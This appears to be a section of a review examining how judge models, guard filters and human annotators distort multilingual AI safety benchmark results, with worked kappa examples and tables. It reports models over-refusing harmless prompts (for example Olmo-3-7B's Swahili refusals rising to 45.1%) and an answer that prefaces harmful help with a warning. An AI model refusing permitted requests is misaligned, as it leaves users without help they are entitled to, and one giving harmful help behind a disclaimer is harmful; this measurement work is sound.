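When Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU, they kept a generated request only if two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, both labelled it unsafe. They required agreement because the guards' labels differed noticeably and they wanted to keep only harmful requests. The rule also removes any harmful request that either guard labels safe. For example, if the generator wrote an insult that only Lithuanians would understand and one guard labelled it safe, the request would be removed, along with the refusal that a model could have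 learned from it. The test set comes from the same filtered pool, so it would not reveal the omission.

This is an inference from RefusEU's design, since nobody has measured how many local harms the filter removed, if any. Islam and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They ran two guard models on the BanglaSafe prompts. These are the shares that each guard labelled unsafe:

| Version of the prompts | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
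|---|---|---|
| English | 92.5% | 99.4% |
| English, another style | 51.5% | 90.2% |
| Formal Bengali | 96.6% | 90.1% |
| Colloquial Bengali | 88.9% | 82.5% |
| Bengali, a third style | 75.7% | 83.9% |

A filter based on Llama Guard 4 would discard about 3% of the formal Bengali prompts, 11% of the colloquial ones and almost half of the English ones in the second style. It would therefore distort the mix of styles more than the balance between English and Bengali. Requiring both guards to agree could only increase the losses.

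PolyGuard's errors vary by language. Sabadin and colleagues gave it hateful sentences that contained no slurs or swearing. It missed 0.7% of them in English, 2.9% in Polish, 15.9% in Arabic and 40.0% in Hindi written in Latin letters. If it missed harmful requests at the same rates, a team that generated 1,000 in each language and kept only those it flagged would keep 993 in English and 600 in Latin-script Hindi. RefusEU probably lost few requests this way, because PolyGuard missed at most 5.5% of the sentences in the seven RefusEU languages that the researchers tested.

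### How kappa measures agreement

Two raters who labelled answers at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters label 100 answers as safe or unsafe. They agree that 40 are unsafe and 40 are safe, and they disagree on the other 20, so their agreement is 80%. Each rater calls 50 answers unsafe in total, so by chance they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

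Now suppose nearly all the items are harmful. Of 100 items, both raters call 90 unsafe and 2 safe. They disagree on the other 8, with each rater calling 4 of them unsafe. They agree on 92% of the items, but they would agree on almost 89% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.29. The set that RefusEU filtered was similarly lopsided, because its generator was meant to write harmful requests. The models compared for the filtering gave the same label more than 90% of the time, which is weak evidence that they could identify the few harmless requests.

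Even a high kappa shows only that raters are consistent. Two models that both miss the same slur agree perfectly about it.

### Judges and annotators in Bengali

To check BanglaSafe's judge, Claude Opus 4.7, two native speakers labelled 300 answers without seeing its labels. The team also compared the judge with other models on much larger sets of answers. For these figures, partly unsafe answers count as unsafe:

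| Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two human annotators | 0.586 |
| Judge and first annotator | 0.666 |
| Judge and second annotator | 0.557 |
| Judge and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.787 |
| Judge and gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.667 |
| Judge and Llama Guard 4 | 0.014 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard 4 | 0.102 |

The judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. This is a good result for the judge, but the annotators were not a firm standard. Their agreement with each other fell to a kappa of 0.286 when they had to use all four labels, from refusal to strictly harmful.

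Gemini and Claude agreed more closely than any pair that included a person. They also ranked the 18 tested models almost identically, so the ranking doesn't depend on choosing Claude over Gemini. Errors that both judges make could still affect it.

Islam and colleagues interpret Llama Guard's near-zero kappa as the result of a difference in threshold. Llama Guard flagged 15.4% of the answers, close to the 15.8% that the judge called strictly harmful in the same comparison. The other guard flagged 62.1%, closer to the judge's total when partly unsafe answers are included. A guard that flags only the worst answers will often disagree with a judge that uses a broader definition of harm.

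A threshold difference can't explain the whole result, however. If the judge, which called about 53.6% of all answers unsafe, had agreed with every Llama Guard flag, the two would have agreed on 61.8% of answers, compared with 47.5% by chance, and kappa would have been about 0.27. The actual kappa of 0.014 implies that the judge called only about 56% of the flagged answers unsafe, hardly more than its rate for all answers. Llama Guard's flags therefore contained almost no information about the judge's verdicts, and lowering its threshold would probably not fix that.

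Llama Guard flagged 96.6% of the formal Bengali prompts, so its trouble was probably not an inability to read Bengali. Even for the plain English prompts, it flagged only 18.9% of the answers. It evidently recognises harmful requests more easily than harmful answers, so a guard that works well as a filter for requests may be a poor judge of answers.

### Igbo and Swahili labels that change in translation

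*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tests models that can fetch a web page before answering a harmful request. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or more as harmful. Native speakers scored 400 answers in each of three languages, and their scores matched GPT-4o's for 85% of the English answers, 81% of the Chinese and 78% of the Hindi.

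The researchers had no native speakers to check the labels in the four lower-resource languages. Instead, they translated a sample of answers into English and had GPT-4o grade them again:

| Language | Answers | Same label | Harmful, original | Harmful, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 163 | 72.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% |
| Swahili | 148 | 83.1% | 51.4% | 58.8% |
| Lao | 75 | 82.7% | 49.3% | 58.7% |
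| Haitian Creole | 76 | 94.7% | 48.7% | 51.3% |

In Igbo, the labels of 31 answers changed from safe to harmful and 14 changed the other way. GPT-4o may have missed harmful content in Igbo, or the translation system may have turned muddled Igbo into clear English. An Igbo speaker could tell which by reading the 45 answers.

Another check points in the opposite direction. Gemini graded answers in their original languages and, in all four, labelled fewer of them harmful than GPT-4o did. The true rates could therefore be higher or lower than the published ones. The same uncertainty applies to other studies, including MultiJail, which also translated answers into English before GPT-4 graded them.

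An answer labelled "safe" can also be unusable rather than a refusal. GPT-4o judged answers from four small models, and another model sorted the ones it had labelled safe. In English, 70.1% of these were refusals and 23.8% were unusable, for example because the small model had misunderstood the task. In Igbo, 27.3% were refusals and 71.1% were unusable. No person checked this sorting, but the difference is large and fits the small models' poor comprehension of Igbo.

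### Warnings followed by help

In the joint exercise by government institutes, Vij and colleagues compared a judge model with human annotators in ten languages. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four, including Swahili, they disagreed on 5% or less.

These are raw disagreement rates, which can make a judge look better than it is. Across the two models tested, annotators accepted about four fifths of the answers on average, so a judge that approved everything would have disagreed with them only about a fifth of the time, close to the Japanese figure.

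The automatic judge and the human annotators disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what such a test needs and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the answer as factual and noted the warning, but the annotators thought the answer's tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

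Clearer instructions might fix this type of error. BanglaSafe's judge, for instance, has a rule to grade an answer that opens with a refusal by what follows. Missing local knowledge is harder to fix. The Cantonese annotators reported that the judge did not account for regional context or recognise that some seemingly private information was deliberately public.

Human labels had problems too. Some annotators changed their minds when they read the same prompt again.

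### Harmless prompts that people consider harmful

Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts to check a sample of MSafeTemp in 11 languages the experts spoke. One or two raters per language made 600 judgments in total. They rated the prompts as natural (4.43 out of 5) and culturally fitting (4.46), and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels. But they agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, often because a softened or fictional version of a harmful request still seemed harmful.

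The raters were evidently stricter than the judge model, which had already removed many doubtful prompts. In the HarmBench part of the dataset, the judge rejected 39% of the candidates meant to be harmless, and about three quarters of those rejections were because it considered the prompts still unsafe.

Measured over-refusal may therefore be much too high. On the HarmBench part, gpt-oss-20b refused 31.8% of the supposedly harmless prompts. If 35% of the prompts were really harmful and all the refusals fell among those, its true over-refusal rate would be zero. If the refusals were spread evenly across harmful and harmless prompts, the rate would still be 31.8%.

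The largest increases are harder to attribute to mislabelled prompts alone. Olmo-3-7B's refusal rate in Swahili, for example, rose from 0.3% to 45.1% after training. Even if 35 of every 100 Swahili prompts were mislabelled and Olmo refused all of them, it would still have refused about 10 of the remaining 65.

Other over-refusal tests may have the same problem. The team's judge classified about 20% of the supposedly harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a widely used English test, as harmful. That figure also comes from a model, so it needs a human check too.

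### Whether guard models judge words or behaviour

Sabadin and colleagues ran five moderation systems on HateCheck sentences in 11 languages to test their claim that such systems judge words instead of behaviour. Each system had to score hateful sentences without slurs above harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as one that quotes an insult to condemn it. The study checked the scores against the labels that native speakers had given the sentences when HateCheck was built.

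The table shows AUC for the models, and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless sentences) for the word list and the annotators. A score of 0.5 on either measure is no better than guessing. The first column gives the average over nine languages, including English, Spanish and Mandarin.

| System | Nine languages | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
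| HurtLex word list | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native-speaker annotators | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The five systems did clearly worse than the annotators in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems' decisions still depend largely on form.

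The word list's result supports this, but the larger guard models' results do not. The hateful sentences contain no slurs or swearing, so a system that relied on offensive words could not have averaged 0.81. Group names may help the models, but many of the harmless sentences name the same groups, so the models must also be detecting some of the meaning. Their mistakes show that they detect less of it than a native speaker would, but that gap could have causes other than a reliance on vocabulary.

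The human standard is also uneven. In French, the annotators called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful, and all three guard models did about as well as the annotators. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't show whether a system designed to recognise behaviour would do better, because none of the five was. They also used the guard models outside their intended task of checking requests to a chatbot.

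The finding about Arabic and Hindi is more useful to dataset builders. Moving from the small Qwen3Guard to the 8B version greatly improved the average in nine languages but barely helped in these two. PolyGuard did no better in them, although its training data included both. A team that upgraded its filter could therefore get cleaner Spanish data but Arabic data as unreliable as before, even as the filter's average score across all languages improved.

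### Which earlier results depend on the judge

Judge errors can create a gap between languages or hide one. If a share p of answers is truly harmful, and the judge catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

measured rate = s · p + f · (1 − p).

Suppose 20% of answers are harmful in both English and Hausa, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers in each language. If it catches 90% of the harmful answers in English but only 50% in Hausa, the measured harm rates are 22% in English and 14% in Hausa, so Hausa looks safer.

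This kind of error is especially likely to affect the comparison of localised and translated prompts in MSafeTemp. Localised prompts mostly drew fewer unsafe answers, but the same result could appear if the judge failed to recognise local slurs and groups. Two judges from another model family confirmed the direction of the main results on 5,000 answers, though they might lack the same local knowledge.

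Judge error could affect some of the RefusEU training results, because the same two guards that filtered the data also graded the trained models, with GPT-4o-mini settling disagreements. It is unlikely to explain a fall in unsafe answers from about 60% to 3%, but it could explain differences of a percentage point or two between training mixtures. The 8B model often switched languages, so judge error could also have favoured its English-only training if the guards grade English answers differently.

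In BanglaSafe, the comparison between styles is sturdier than the one between languages. These are the shares of answers that the two guard models flagged:

| Guard model | English | Formal Bengali | Colloquial Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 54.0% | 74.4% | 53.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 18.9% | 22.4% | 20.1% |

Like the judge, both guards flagged more answers as unsafe in formal than in colloquial Bengali, though the gap was about 2 points for Llama Guard 4 and 21 for gpt-oss-safeguard. Both guards also flagged more answers in formal Bengali than in English, whereas the judge counted more strictly harmful answers in English.

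Several other results do not depend on a judge model. People labelled the answers in the 2023 test of GPT-4 with AdvBench, in Marx and Dunaiski's tests, and in the joint exercise. The audits counted datasets and searched for words. The AUC measurements inside models use labels that came with the prompts, so translation errors are a bigger concern there than judge errors.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* reports that, on average, ten models agreed to fetch a web page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in six other languages. The researchers counted these calls directly from the models' output, so errors in grading the answers could not have produced the gap.
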